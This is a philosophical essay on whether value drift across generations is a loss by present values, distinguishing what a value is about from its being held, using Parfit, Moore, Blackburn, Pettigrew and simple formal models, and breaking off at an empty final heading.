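# Whether present values require descendants to share them or only to realize their objects

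## The question: what a value is about and what it is to hold it

Value drift is change, over generations, in what people care about for its own sake. It has happened throughout history and will very likely continue. Writers on ethics and the long-term future disagree about how to judge it. Some think any such change is a loss by the standards of the people whose values disappear. Others think later generations could care about quite different things without anything going wrong. Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between what a value is about and the fact that somebody holds it.

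Suppose that in the year 3000 nobody cares about beauty. People admire economy of material, and they build their bridges, terraces and observatories with as little stone and steel as will stand up. A visitor from the present would find many of their valleys beautiful, though the inhabitants admire them for their thrift. If someone alive today wants there to be beauty in the far future, would this future give them what they want?

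### Objects, holders and standards

The object of a value is what the value is about, such as beings faring well or beautiful things existing. Holding a value means caring about its object for its own sake and being disposed to act on that care. If the people of the year 3000 lived among beautiful things but didn't care about beauty for its own sake, the object of the value would exist without any of them holding the value.

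Holding a value takes more than agreeing that something is good. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, discusses four conditions that Samuel Scheffler proposed for valuing a thing. The person believes the thing valuable, is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, experiences those emotions as appropriate, and tends to treat facts about it as reasons for action. Kubala argues that the belief is unnecessary. His example is Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time but is living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship and catches the excitement. Rafael watches the matches, is downcast when Germany loses, and sees nothing odd in feeling that way, yet he still denies that football has any value. Kubala argues that Rafael values it anyway. The opposite case, in which people believe something valuable without valuing it, matters more here. The people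 of the year 3000 might all agree, if asked, that beauty is a fine thing, but never make any effort for its sake.

"Drift" here means any change in what people care about for its own sake, whatever caused it and whether or not it is bad. Much of what looks like drift is not a change of this kind. For example, if the people who once disapproved of lending money at interest had seen what loans do in a modern economy, many of them might have changed their minds without changing what they ultimately wanted.

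The remaining question is what standard to judge the future by. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism about value as the claim that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Anti-realists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* lists three kinds of anti-realist: those who think moral judgements do not aim at truth, those who think they aim at truth but always fail, and those who think moral facts exist but depend on us. These differences matter little for judging the far future, because anti-realists of all three kinds care about things and can judge a future by what they care about.

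A realist can also ask whether later generations have come closer to the truth about value. An anti-realist has no such truth to check against, and so can rank possible futures only by present values, meaning whatever a person now cares about for its own sake. These values differ from person to person, so strictly speaking each judge has their own standard.

### The argument that all drift is a loss

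Nesov's *Value Deathism* (2010) responds to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the economist Robin Hanson, who had both written that they could accept descendants with different values (Hanson's phrase was "ok (if not ideal)"). Nesov compared them to people who see no way to avoid death and so talk themselves into thinking it is fine. He argued that whether anyone can stop values from drifting is a separate question from whether the drift is bad. Whether the change is sudden or gradual, the future "won't be optimized according to our values", and he considered that a loss even if nobody can prevent it.

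Spelled out for an anti-realist, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The only standard for judging the future is present values.
2. Descendants will hold other values.
3. A future whose inhabitants hold other values ranks lower by present values.
4. So value drift is a loss.

Premise (1) is anti-realism applied to the question, and it is less arrogant than it looks. Descendants will no doubt rank their own world highly by their own values. The anti-realist can grant that and still point out that a person judging now has only their own values to judge by.

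The historical record supports (2), at least for some values. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, gives examples from the West. Sustainability became a widely endorsed value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Privacy was once a physical notion and is now largely about information. Chastity has lost much of its moral weight since the 1960s, and birth outside marriage, a grave matter in England until the early twentieth century, now arguably has no moral weight. Hopster also borrows the philosopher John Danaher's list of ways moral outlooks can differ. They can differ in what they treat as good, whose good matters, which goods take priority, and what pattern they call for (such as the greatest total or enough for everyone). So descendants could care about welfare as much as anyone does today and still hold different values, because they care about the welfare of more kinds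 of creature or want it spread differently.

The scope of (2) is less clear. One commenter on Nesov's essay distinguished the values of modern, educated Westerners from a core that all human civilizations have shared, such as not stabbing someone who has just saved your life. Nearly all of Hopster's examples are local values outside this core, so they are poor evidence that the core will disappear too, though they don't show that it will last.

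The problem is with (3), which is easily mistaken for a consequence of (1) because "present values are the standard" sounds like "present values are what the future has to contain". But a standard doesn't have to be part of what it measures, just as a ruler doesn't have to be part of the plank. If a person cares that beautiful things exist, a future scores well by that person's values when it contains beautiful things. Whether its inhabitants share the person's attitude is a separate fact about the future, and (1) and (2) do not imply that the person cares about it.

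Expressivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe a moral reality, have had to make much the same point in their own defense. Critics have charged that, on this view, torture would become acceptable if people came to approve of it. Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, replies that this confuses a change in his judgements with a change in what makes torture wrong. He disapproves of torture because of the pain it causes, not because of his own attitude towards it. If he suddenly became enthusiastic about torture, he might well declare it right, but he would be misguided because torture would still cause the same pain.

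Philosophers disagree about how to put this. Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, denies that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it, and he takes the claim he is denying to mean "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, doing so wouldn't be wrong". Berker (2020) objects in *Quasi-Dependence* that the two claims differ in meaning. Suppose an act is required because it maximizes happiness. It may both be true that the act would not be required if it did not maximize happiness, and that it would not maximize happiness if it were not required. But the act is required because it maximizes happiness, and not the other way around. Blackburn therefore still has to explain what "because" means. The objection looks sound, but we can rank futures without that explanation. We only need to check whether a future's rank changes when we change the attitudes and keep the dogs' pain the same.

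An anti-realist can still say that beauty in the year 3000 has value by today's valuations, even if nobody then cares about it. The price of a diamond, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an example of a fact that depends on us, might suggest otherwise, because a diamond is worth $1000 only as long as people think so. But economists routinely calculate what one year's goods would have sold for at another year's prices, and the answer does not depend on what the first year's buyers would have paid. Premise (1) similarly applies today's valuations to the year 3000. Some values may lapse with their last holder, because the holder wants the object only on condition that somebody still cares about it (these are persistence-conditional values). That condition would belong to those particular values and does not follow from anti-realism.

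### Two ways for a future to rank lower

To see what (3) would need, let V be the function that ranks whole histories of the world by one person's present values. V ranks whole histories because people care about what happens after they die. As another of Nesov's commenters observed, nobody would accept $1000 a year before dying on condition that someone tortured their family a minute after the death. Let W be the function on which descendants act. A single W is a simplification, since real descendants will be many people with many aims.

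Now split a history into x, which is what gets made and how things go, and a, which is who holds which values. Descendants who share V would bring about some history (x, a). Descendants who act on W bring about another, (x′, a′). Premise (3) amounts to the claim that V(x, a) is greater than V(x′, a′), and the difference between them has two parts:

V(x, a) − V(x′, a′) = [V(x, a) − V(x, a′)] + [V(x, a′) − V(x′, a′)]

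The first bracket compares two histories that contain the same things and differ in attitudes. The history (x, a′) is the year 3000 as described above, provided its valleys are as lovely as the ones that lovers of beauty would have built. The second bracket keeps the attitudes fixed and compares what gets made. (Adding the brackets assumes that V measures how much better one history is than another, and not only which is better.)

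So a difference between W and V lowers a history's rank only if V itself depends on who holds which values, or if the difference changes what gets made. If neither is true, both brackets are zero and drift does not lower the rank. But x and a cannot always be separated. A friendship exists only if the friends have certain attitudes, so removing those attitudes from a also removes the friendship from x. For attitude-involving goods like this, a change in attitudes is also a change in the object.

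Nesov's complaint concerns the second bracket. He writes about the end result, and worries that people who aim at something else will make something else. Suppose that V depends on x alone, that both sets of descendants face the same options, and that each set always gets the best available by its own values. Then descendants who share V reach the top of V's ranking. Descendants who act on W cannot end up higher, but they can end up level if the history that is best by W is also among the best by V. The argument therefore shows that descendants who act on W do no better by V, while (3) requires that they do worse. Nesov's stronger claim, that the future will not be anywhere near as good as it could have been, needs a further thesis, known as the fragility of value, about how steeply V falls when aims are slightly off.

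People seldom achieve the best available outcome by their own standards. If descendants who share V can make mistakes, even the "no higher" claim fails, because competent descendants with other aims might have produced a history that ranks higher by V. A complaint about drift must therefore be that the outcome is worse than what descendants who share V would in fact have brought about, not just that it is worse than the best possible.

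Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that training reveals little about what an AI will want later, and that minds which feel joy or embody value are rare, so a future belonging to AIs would have little value. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants whom selection or training had changed, including human ones.

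This reductio works only on readers who already think ordinary human drift is harmless, and Nesov, for one, had said that gradual drift carries the same risks as sudden change. Hanson's other reply is more relevant because it bears on what the future would contain. He doubts that joy is rare among possible minds and thinks it is likely to be common. If he is right, descendants with very foreign aims might still have a great deal of something that people now care about, and (3) would be factually false for that value. Hanson offers this as a doubt and does not argue for it at length, so the matter remains open.

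### Four futures

Whether descendants share a value and whether they realize its object are independent questions, which gives four cases. Here they are for beauty.

| | Beautiful things exist | Beautiful things do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants care about beauty | They love beautiful things, and their valleys are full of them. | They love beautiful things as much as anyone does today. Everyone leaves the building to someone else, and they live among gray sheds. |
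| Descendants do not care about beauty | They build for economy of material, and the valleys come out lovely anyway. | They build for economy of material, and the most economical structure turns out to be a gray shed. |

The aim is the same in both cells of the bottom row, but thrift happens to produce different things in each. So we can't tell which column the future falls in just from knowing that W is not V.

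People tend to forget the top right cell when they worry about drift. Another commenter on Nesov's essay raised this case by asking whether it matters more that people of the future share your values or that your values are fulfilled, and added that if everyone relies on others to do the work, nothing will happen. Descendants could also share a value and fail to fulfill it for reasons other than laziness. They could love beauty but be too poor to make any, or be mistaken about how to make it.

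A value satisfied by its object alone ranks the table by columns. The two futures with lovely valleys tie for first place, the two with sheds tie for last, and drift by itself makes no difference. A value that also gives weight to whether descendants hold it breaks the ties. For example, a future could score 1 if the beautiful things exist and 0 if not, plus k if descendants care about beauty. Lovely valleys then score 1 + k with descendants who care about beauty and 1 without them, while sheds score k with such descendants and 0 without them. Drift now lowers the score by k even when the valleys come out the same.

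The size of k also determines how the two middle cases rank. If k is below 1, descendants who have beauty without loving it rank above descendants who love beauty but have only sheds. If k is above 1, the order flips, which would be a strange way to care about beauty, though perhaps not about a religion. Someone might also give credit for caring only where there is something beautiful to care about, in which case both kinds of shed score 0. On that scoring, and on the additive one with k below 1, a person who wants descendants to love beauty should still prefer the thrifty builders of the year 3000 to faithful descendants who would have put up sheds.

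## Whether a value still applies when nobody holds it

The thrifty people of the year 3000 don't care about beauty, so none of them would mind if their valleys turned out ugly. Whether a lover of beauty today should mind depends on whether they want the valleys to be beautiful even when nobody cares about beauty. People seldom specify this when they say what they want.

### Desires that expire

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes some desires as conditional on their own persistence. For example, if you want to swim tonight when the moon comes up, you probably want this only if you still feel like it then. If by moonrise you would rather stay by the fire, nothing has gone wrong, and it would be odd to swim just because you wanted to in the afternoon. Desires are often conditional in this way when we expect their fulfilment to please us or their frustration to upset us, because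 we can expect neither once the desire has gone.

Other desires are not conditional in this way. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her life's ambitions and her fears for them. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that the feeling will fade, but he wants her to succeed even if he has forgotten her by then.

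Wishes about what happens after one's death are the clearest examples. Someone who thinks death is the end can't want something for the year 3000 on condition that they still want it then, because they know they won't.

This settles less about the far future than it seems to, because Parfit's condition concerns one person's own desire. Over many generations, the natural condition is that *somebody* still holds the value, and people can make their wishes depend on that even though they will die. The founder of a chess club may hope that it goes on meeting for centuries, provided there are people who want to play. If people lose interest in chess and the club stops meeting, her hope has not been frustrated.

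To see what follows for each kind of value, let o be 1 if the object exists at the later time and 0 if it does not, and let h be 1 if somebody then holds the value and 0 if nobody does. The loss, counted by the present holder's value, is

- 1 − o for an unconditional value,
- h(1 − o) for a persistence-conditional value.

With an unconditional value, h does not appear at all, so the object alone settles the matter. With a persistence-conditional value, the loss disappears as soon as h is 0. So neither kind of value gives its holder a complaint against drift as such. An unconditional value gives a complaint about drift that leads to a missing object, and a persistence-conditional value doesn't give even that. (A founder who would be sorry to see the love of chess disappear has a different kind of value, one that is partly about being held.)

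The second formula also provides a test, because it implies that removing a value is as good a remedy as supplying its object. If too few people can find a chess partner, finding them partners and having them lose interest in the game would be equally good solutions. Few people feel that way about cruelty. Someone who wants animals not to suffer would not think it helped if everybody stopped minding the suffering.

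One of Parfit's cases seems to count against unconditional values. A man works for fifty years to save Venice and makes regular payments to a preservation fund. His two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviors, and if asked, he says he wants this even if he later stops caring. Then he develops a new passion and does stop caring. The question is whether he still has a reason to pay.

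Parfit was criticizing the theory that a rational person tries to fulfil all the desires of their whole life, giving them equal weight no matter when they occur. If long-lasting desires count for more and the man has only a few years left, his fifty years of wanting to save Venice may outweigh everything he will ever want again. Under the theory, he should then keep paying for something he will never again care about. Parfit also gives an example from his own life. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted most of all to be a poet, and wanted this even if other careers later tempted him. He lost the desire without coming to think less of poetry. He thinks most people would find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems.

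That sounds right, but it doesn't show that unconditional desires expire. It concerns what the later person has reason to do, not how the earlier person ranks the outcome. At 24, Parfit could rank a life with poems above a life without them, but it doesn't follow that the older man has to write one. Similarly, a lover of beauty can rank a year 3000 full of gray sheds very low while granting that its inhabitants, given what they value, have no reason to pull the sheds down.

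The ranking also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is bad *for* the person ranking the outcomes. Suppose a flood destroys Venice after the man's death. Parfit considers the view that this would make the man's life go worse if he had spent fifty years trying to prevent it, but not if he had merely wished the city well. Parfit finds both the claim about the fifty years and its denial defensible. Somebody who loves Venice can leave that question open and still think the city's destruction would be terrible.

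### Condemning what everyone approves of

One objection to anti-realists is that they can't hold unconditional values, because on their view torture would become acceptable once people approved of it. This objection does hold against the simplest form of subjectivism, on which a thing is good at a time if the people of that time approve of it. Here is how that view would rank two futures, one in which people treat dogs kindly and one in which everybody kicks dogs and thoroughly approves of it. The numbers are invented.

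| | Kind future | Cruel future |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by present attitudes | 8 | −10 |
| Rank by the attitudes of those living in it | 8 | 9 |

Simple subjectivism compares the futures using the bottom row, so it ranks the cruel future one point higher. It also implies that one can improve any future by getting its inhabitants to like it. An anti-realist who uses the top row avoids both results. The objection therefore succeeds against simple subjectivism, and the remaining question is whether an anti-realist can justify using the top row.

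Simon Blackburn's *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy* (2002) describes moralizing as a practical activity in which we express attitudes and put pressure on people's plans and conduct. We nevertheless talk as though there were a moral reality. Blackburn thinks this talk is fine, and that philosophers are mistaken to demand a special fact behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, someone for whom "stealing is wrong" does little more than express disapproval of stealing may still say that stealing would remain wrong whatever anyone thought of it.

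When we judge a world where everyone, ourselves included, has come to approve of kicking dogs, we use the attitudes we have now. As with torture, the pain we object to is the same in that world. To call the kicking harmless because everyone there approves of it, we would have to believe that human disapproval was the only thing ever wrong with it. Blackburn regards this as a moral opinion, and an absurd one. Anti-realists can hold it, but anti-realism doesn't require them to.

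The philosopher Nick Zangwill objected that Blackburn's account makes the independence of morality optional. It implies that a person who thinks that calling an act wrong makes it wrong merely has bad moral views, whereas Zangwill thought that such a person has failed to grasp what "wrong" means. Sinclair accepts the point about meaning and argues that expressivists can explain it. He imagines Freddy, who uses the word "blad" for whatever he disapproves of and regards every use he makes of it as correct. If someone asks Freddy why kicking dogs is blad, he can answer only that he thinks it is or that he disapproves of it, and neither answer gives anybody else a reason to join him. Expressivists hold that the purpose of moral language is to help people coordinate their attitudes and actions, and "blad" is useless for that. To serve that purpose, a word has to apply independently of its speaker's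 say-so, whether or not there is a moral reality.

Sweetness poses a harder problem. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* points out that most people readily agree that brownies would not be sweet if our taste were different. Yet one could copy Blackburn's reasoning and insist that sugar makes brownies sweet, whatever anyone's tongue is like. If the reasoning doesn't work for sweetness, why does it work for wrongness? People do seem to treat the two differently. The paper cites findings, reported by Neil Levy, that children often accept that a boy may wear a dress to school if the teacher permits it, but still think it wrong for one child to hit another even if the teacher allows it.

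The paper's solution borrows an idea from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, which the word "oval" illustrates. The shapes we call oval are a rather arbitrary collection geometrically, and we group them together only because they look egg-shaped to us. But once our eyesight has picked out the collection, whether a shape belongs to it depends on the shape's geometry. If human vision changed so that eggs looked square, eggs would still be oval. The paper proposes that wrongness works the same way. Our actual feelings pick out certain features of acts, such as causing pain for fun, and an act with those features is wrong in any world, however people there feel about it. Whether something is sweet, however, depends on the responses of whoever is tasting it.

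An anti-realist can judge the year 3000 this way without settling how ordinary people use "wrong". They only need a standard that works like "oval", which anyone can adopt by saying whose attitudes they mean.

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, asked of his own view how much comfort this gives. On that view, the things that count as values are exactly those we would be inclined to value if conditions were ideal. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains these terms. To value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who wishes the craving would go away does not value the drug. The ideal conditions involve being vividly acquainted, in imagination, with what the thing would be like. "We" means everyone who shares the relevant dispositions, which in the extreme case may be only the speaker.

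The answer then depends on whether "we" means us as we actually are or whoever is alive at the time. If it means us as we actually are, kicking dogs is still bad in the cruel future. Lewis wrote that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it "comes too close for comfort". It comes close because the people of the cruel future can tie their word "value" to their own dispositions in the same way, and on the same theory what they then say about value will be true.

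This does not prove the dog-kickers mistaken, which will disappoint anyone who hoped for a proof. A person can still rank futures by present values without one.

The fixed standard need not include every attitude a person has. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, challenges Lewis with the example of someone who cares about having spotlessly clean surroundings but doubts that this is of any great value. This person could easily think it no loss if people in the year 3000 were happy in a mess. Their concern for cleanliness is more like the desire for a moonlight swim than the concern for the stranger on the train.

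### The young man and the nobleman

People face a small version of this problem within their own lives. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel sees two ways for him to respond. If he is convinced that his future values are worthless, he can refuse to take them into account now. Or he can treat all his values, present and future, as preferences that fall under a higher principle, "Live in the life-style of your choice", and make sure he can still become respectable later.

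Parfit thinks that a person with real ideals cannot take the second course. It would require the young man to avoid signing petitions or joining political movements that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, unless an impartial calculation over his whole life justified doing so. He could give his later ideals less weight because he might never hold them, but not because he now finds them contemptible. Parfit concludes that where reasons depend on ideals, a rational person must give priority to the ideals they now accept.

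Parfit bases this partly on the claim that some ideals are better justified than others, which some anti-realists will not want to accept. They can reach much the same conclusion from the difference between conditional and unconditional desires. Nagel's list could describe a young man with either kind. If his liking for risk is a taste he would happily give up with age, he loses nothing by having a placid middle age, and he might as well keep his options open. If he despises caution and would despise it in himself at fifty, he has an unconditional value, and being content later would not satisfy it.

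Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman has no such ambiguity. In several years the nobleman will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is someone else.

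When the middle-aged man asks his wife to let him keep the land, she may feel that he cannot release her from the promise, because she didn't make it to *him*. Parfit uses the case to discuss whether one life can contain successive selves. It also shows someone acting on an unconditional value while knowing that he may lose it. The young nobleman wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he remains a socialist, and he needs no theory of moral facts to want this.

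However, the story is less helpful on what anyone may do to later generations. The nobleman is disposing of an inheritance that will be his, whereas a generation that tied up the resources of the year 3000 would be binding people who had agreed to nothing. Those people could say, with more justification than the middle-aged nobleman, that the promise was not theirs.

### Giving later values some weight now

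Richard Pettigrew thinks Nagel's rebel and Parfit's nobleman both leave something out. His *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), written for Open for Debate, summarizes a book he wrote after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. Many people who were fairly indifferent to parenthood become devoted to it once a child arrives. Someone deciding whether to adopt therefore knows that adopting will probably change the values by which they judge it.

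Pettigrew proposes that a person in this position think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values. The present self has the power to decide until it passes that power to the next self. Since the decision affects later selves, the present self owes their values some weight, though it may be allowed to give its own a bit more. It may also owe something to earlier selves who made sacrifices for it.

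A small example shows how this works. Suppose that your present self rates staying childless at 7 and being a parent at 4, and that if you adopted, your later self would rate being a parent at 12. If you don't adopt, your values stay as they are. Let w be the weight of your present self and 1 − w the weight of your later self. Then staying childless scores 7 whatever w is, and adopting scores

4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w.

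Adopting wins if w is less than 5/8. With equal weights it scores 8 and you should adopt, although you don't now want to. If your present self has three quarters of the weight, it scores 6 and you should not. Pettigrew says that the duty to other selves does not fix the weights exactly, so in a case like this either choice could be rational. (The sum also assumes that a point means the same to both selves, which is a lot to assume about people who care about different things.)

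Pettigrew mentions that the problem of changing values also arises for whole societies when they think about shaping the far future. Some of his reasons seem to apply even better to successive generations than to a single life. Decisions made now will affect descendants, who are literally other people, and everyone alive has benefited from sacrifices that earlier generations made.

At 25 years to a generation, there will be about 39 more generations by the year 3000. If all of them count equally, the present one has a fortieth of the weight, and "a bit more" than a fortieth is still very little. Suppose a society can either create lovely valleys or build gray sheds and bring up its children to love them. Present people rate the valleys at 10 and the sheds at 0. Assume for simplicity that all later generations would give the same rating, which is 8 for the valleys if they grew up with those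 and 9 for the sheds if they were brought up to love them. With a present weight of w, the valleys score 8 + 2w and the sheds 9 − 9w, so the sheds score higher whenever w is below 1/11, which is well above a fortieth.

The sheds win because the society has produced judges who like them. The same thing can happen in a single life, since the adoptive parent's devotion is also an effect of the choice. But a present self with, say, two thirds of the weight can reject a later self whose enthusiasms it finds appalling, while a present generation with a fortieth of the weight can't reject much. If w is supposed to prevent this, someone has to set it, presumably according to present values.

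An anti-realist should probably say that about the weights in general. Nothing outside people's attitudes requires them to count later values. But many people do care whether later generations get what they want, and this is one of their present values, alongside beauty. They can add a point to a future because the shed-lovers in it are content, without agreeing that the sheds are worth having for their own sake. They can also add nothing for the satisfaction that people in the cruel future get from kicking dogs. So Pettigrew's proposal describes something that present values may contain. It would need a defense that anti-realism does not provide if it were meant as a rival standard that also applies to people who don't care what their descendants want.

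### Values that defer

The values discussed so far have had fixed objects, such as beauty or the welfare of dogs. Some people also care about whatever is really worth caring about, and suspect that they haven't got it quite right. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research group Forethought, uses philosophers' distinction between wanting the good *de re* (of the thing) and *de dicto* (of what is said) to explain the difference. Alice may want to help the poor and believe that this is best. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, she wants the good only *de re*. If she would change course, she wants, at least in part, to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and so she wants the good *de dicto*.

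The second attitude is a deferential value. An anti-realist can have one, but must interpret "whatever turns out to be best" without appealing to independent moral facts. Lewis's theory suggests reading it as "whatever I would value if I were fully and vividly acquainted with the alternatives." Such a value is usually unconditional, because a person who wants the future to contain what she would endorse on reflection wants this whether or not people are still reflecting.

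Deferential values make the *cause* of drift important, because the cause is evidence. Suppose a woman now cares about beauty and thinks there is a 20% chance that full reflection would lead her to care about economy of material instead. She learns that the people of the year 3000 have given up beauty for economy. Suppose first that they started from values like hers and reflected in ways she trusts, and that such reflection ends up where hers would nine times out of ten. Then the probability that economy is what she would endorse rises to

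(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

Suppose instead that the change came about by accident, and was equally likely whatever she would have endorsed. Then the probability that she would endorse the sheds stays at 0.2. If a future that contains what she would endorse is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, a valley full of economical gray sheds has an expected worth of 0.69 if the change came through reflection and 0.2 if it came by accident, though the sheds are identical. So she should treat drift through reflection as a correction and a reason to welcome the sheds, while accidental drift gives her no reason to change her mind about them, even though it could by luck match what she would endorse.

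Selection is like accident in this respect, unless what it selects for happens to correlate with what she would endorse. Forethought gives several possible explanations of why much of the world has moved toward liberal values. One is that societies with such values tend to do better economically. If so, the spread of these values is evidence about what makes a society rich, and at most indirect evidence about what anyone would endorse on reflection. A change made under pressure can also look like the result of reflection. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the American government, received a revelation against it. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of polygamy.

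People rarely know in advance how reflection would change their views. Parfit observes that if you believe you are growing wiser and can already predict a particular change of mind, you have in effect changed your mind. Later views are not always wiser, either. Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. A deferential person who expected such a decline would do better to defer to the past.

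Parfit also sets out a skeptical argument. Why should I assume that I am more likely to be right now than at some other time? This supports giving weight to my future views, and equally to the views of everyone I think is as likely to be right as I am. The argument doesn't apply to someone whose values have fixed objects and who makes no claim to be right. But a deferential person thinks she might be wrong, so she has reason to listen to both descendants and contemporaries, to the extent that she thinks their reflection tracks her own.

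That extent may be small. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People who reflect carefully from different starting points may likewise reach different conclusions, even if nobody makes a mistake. A society's starting point may also be an accident. For example, groups that prized large families might outgrow all the others over several centuries, until everyone prized large families, and philosophers might then examine this value with great care and endorse it. Their reflection would be real, but a woman who wants what *she* would endorse has little reason to defer to it. She would have more reason if she valued whatever her descendants endorse on reflection, wherever they started from. People who call themselves open-minded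 about the future seldom say whether they mean what they would endorse themselves or what their descendants would.

Others would not defer even to the views they themselves would reach after more reflection. Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests ahead of a stranger's, but many people would still buy the present today. Some accept reflection only if it leaves their religion or their environmentalism intact. They would not see a change in descendants' values that crossed those limits as a correction, however much thought went into it, and they would see it as a loss if it left the future without the things they care about.

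## Values that are partly about being held

Friendship consists partly of the attitudes friends have toward each other, so anyone who wants the far future to contain friendship wants descendants to have certain attitudes as well as certain surroundings.

A present value can require descendants to have a certain attitude without requiring them to share the *evaluative outlook* of people today, which here means what people care about for its own sake, and how much. Nearly everyone enjoys a cool breeze on a hot day, but hardly anybody cares for its own sake whether the year 3000 has breezes, or would give up a week's pay to make sure it does. Descendants could feel the same way about beauty, enjoying it whenever they came across it but never thinking it mattered whether there was any.

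### Changing only the outlook

A thought experiment separates the two requirements by comparing two futures with exactly the same paintings, friendships and experiences. In the first, which goes very well by your values, the inhabitants share your outlook. In the second, they don't think beauty or friendship matters for its own sake, or think it matters much less than you do. If the second future lacks something you value, a shared outlook was part of what you wanted. Otherwise, your values required the enjoyment and affection but not the agreement.

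In V(x, a), the ranking of histories by present values, divide the attitudes a into e, those that help to make up goods such as enjoyment and friendship, and u, the outlook. The cost of a change in attitudes is then

V(x, e, u) − V(x, e′, u′) = [V(x, e, u) − V(x, e, u′)] + [V(x, e, u′) − V(x, e′, u′)]

The fixed-world test isolates the first bracket, where only u changes. The second bracket is the value lost when enjoyment and affection are gone. That loss could be enormous, but it doesn't come from disagreeing about what matters.

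People who stopped caring about beauty might also stop painting. The test is designed to exclude this possibility by assuming that the paintings still exist and that people made them for some other reason. A more awkward problem is that some experiences can't stay the same when the outlook changes. A believer's experience of prayer includes the conviction that someone is listening, and nobody could keep that experience after losing the belief. In such cases the outlook is part of the good, so changing the outlook removes some of that good.

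### Beauty that somebody enjoys

G. E. Moore argued that beauty has value even if no one perceives it, against Henry Sidgwick, who held that all goods are states of consciousness. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore asked readers to imagine a beautiful world of mountains, rivers and sunsets and an ugly world, both without minds. He thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, this was one of the most contested claims in the book.

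He soon gave most of the ground back. Moore (1903), in *The Ideal*, the final chapter of the same book, called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. The greatest goods we know, he now held, are personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things. By the time of his *Ethics* (1912) he was treating every good as involving some state of consciousness, much as Sidgwick had. (Moore was a realist about goodness, but an anti-realist can take his judgements as a careful report of what one person cared about.)

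Anyone who pictures the empty world is, in imagination, looking at it, so a preference for the beautiful world may really be a preference for the view. Moore's retreat suggests that he felt some of this problem. However, a person who sets the view aside and still prefers the beautiful world isn't making a mistake, but has a value that the object alone satisfies.

Like the later Moore, most people probably want somebody to enjoy the mountains. On his analysis, the viewer has to see the beautiful qualities and feel an emotion that suits them. Feeling the right emotion at Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be worth little if the listener were unaware of the notes, and not much more if they heard every note but missed the melody. In the best cases, the viewer also correctly believes that the beautiful thing is real.

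None of these elements has much value alone. Under Moore's principle of *organic unities*, a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admiring a lovely valley is worth 20 whether or not it exists, that the valley's existence is worth 1, and that the combination adds 30. An unseen valley is then worth 1, a merely imagined one is worth 20, and a real valley that somebody admires is worth 51.

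As Moore observed, a man can look at a beautiful picture and see nothing beautiful in it. The builders of the year 3000 would be like him if they admired their terraces only for how little stone they took. Their valleys would then score 1 out of a possible 51, so a lover of beauty who agrees with Moore will want descendants to see the valleys' beauty as well as live among it.

But now suppose that the builders walk through the valleys on their days off and are delighted by the lines of the terraces. At work they give beauty no weight, and they would flatten the whole hillside to save a ton of stone, but they never get the chance. The valleys exist and people enjoy them, so the score is 51, although nobody thinks beauty matters for its own sake.

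Moore's own account leaves a little room for the outlook. He thought that knowledge can add greatly to the value of contemplating something beautiful, including the knowledge that its existence is truly good, which the walkers lack. An anti-realist doesn't think there is an independent fact for them to know, but could say that enjoying something is better when the person also approves of its existence. Perhaps it is a little better, but a child delighted by a waterfall has no opinion on whether waterfalls ought to exist, and few people would think her delight worth much less because of that.

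Moore's account has a more serious difficulty. He defines beauty as that which it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this makes it close to a tautology that contemplating beauty is good. The definition also leaves open which of our descendants' enjoyments count. If they were enraptured by gray sheds, Moore would call this an error of taste, and he thought such states of mind were usually bad. An anti-realist can reach the same verdict only by using present taste as the standard. Descendants would then have to find beautiful roughly the things that we do (how roughly depends on how broadly one describes beauty), but they would not have to agree with us about how much delight matters.

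### Loving what is good

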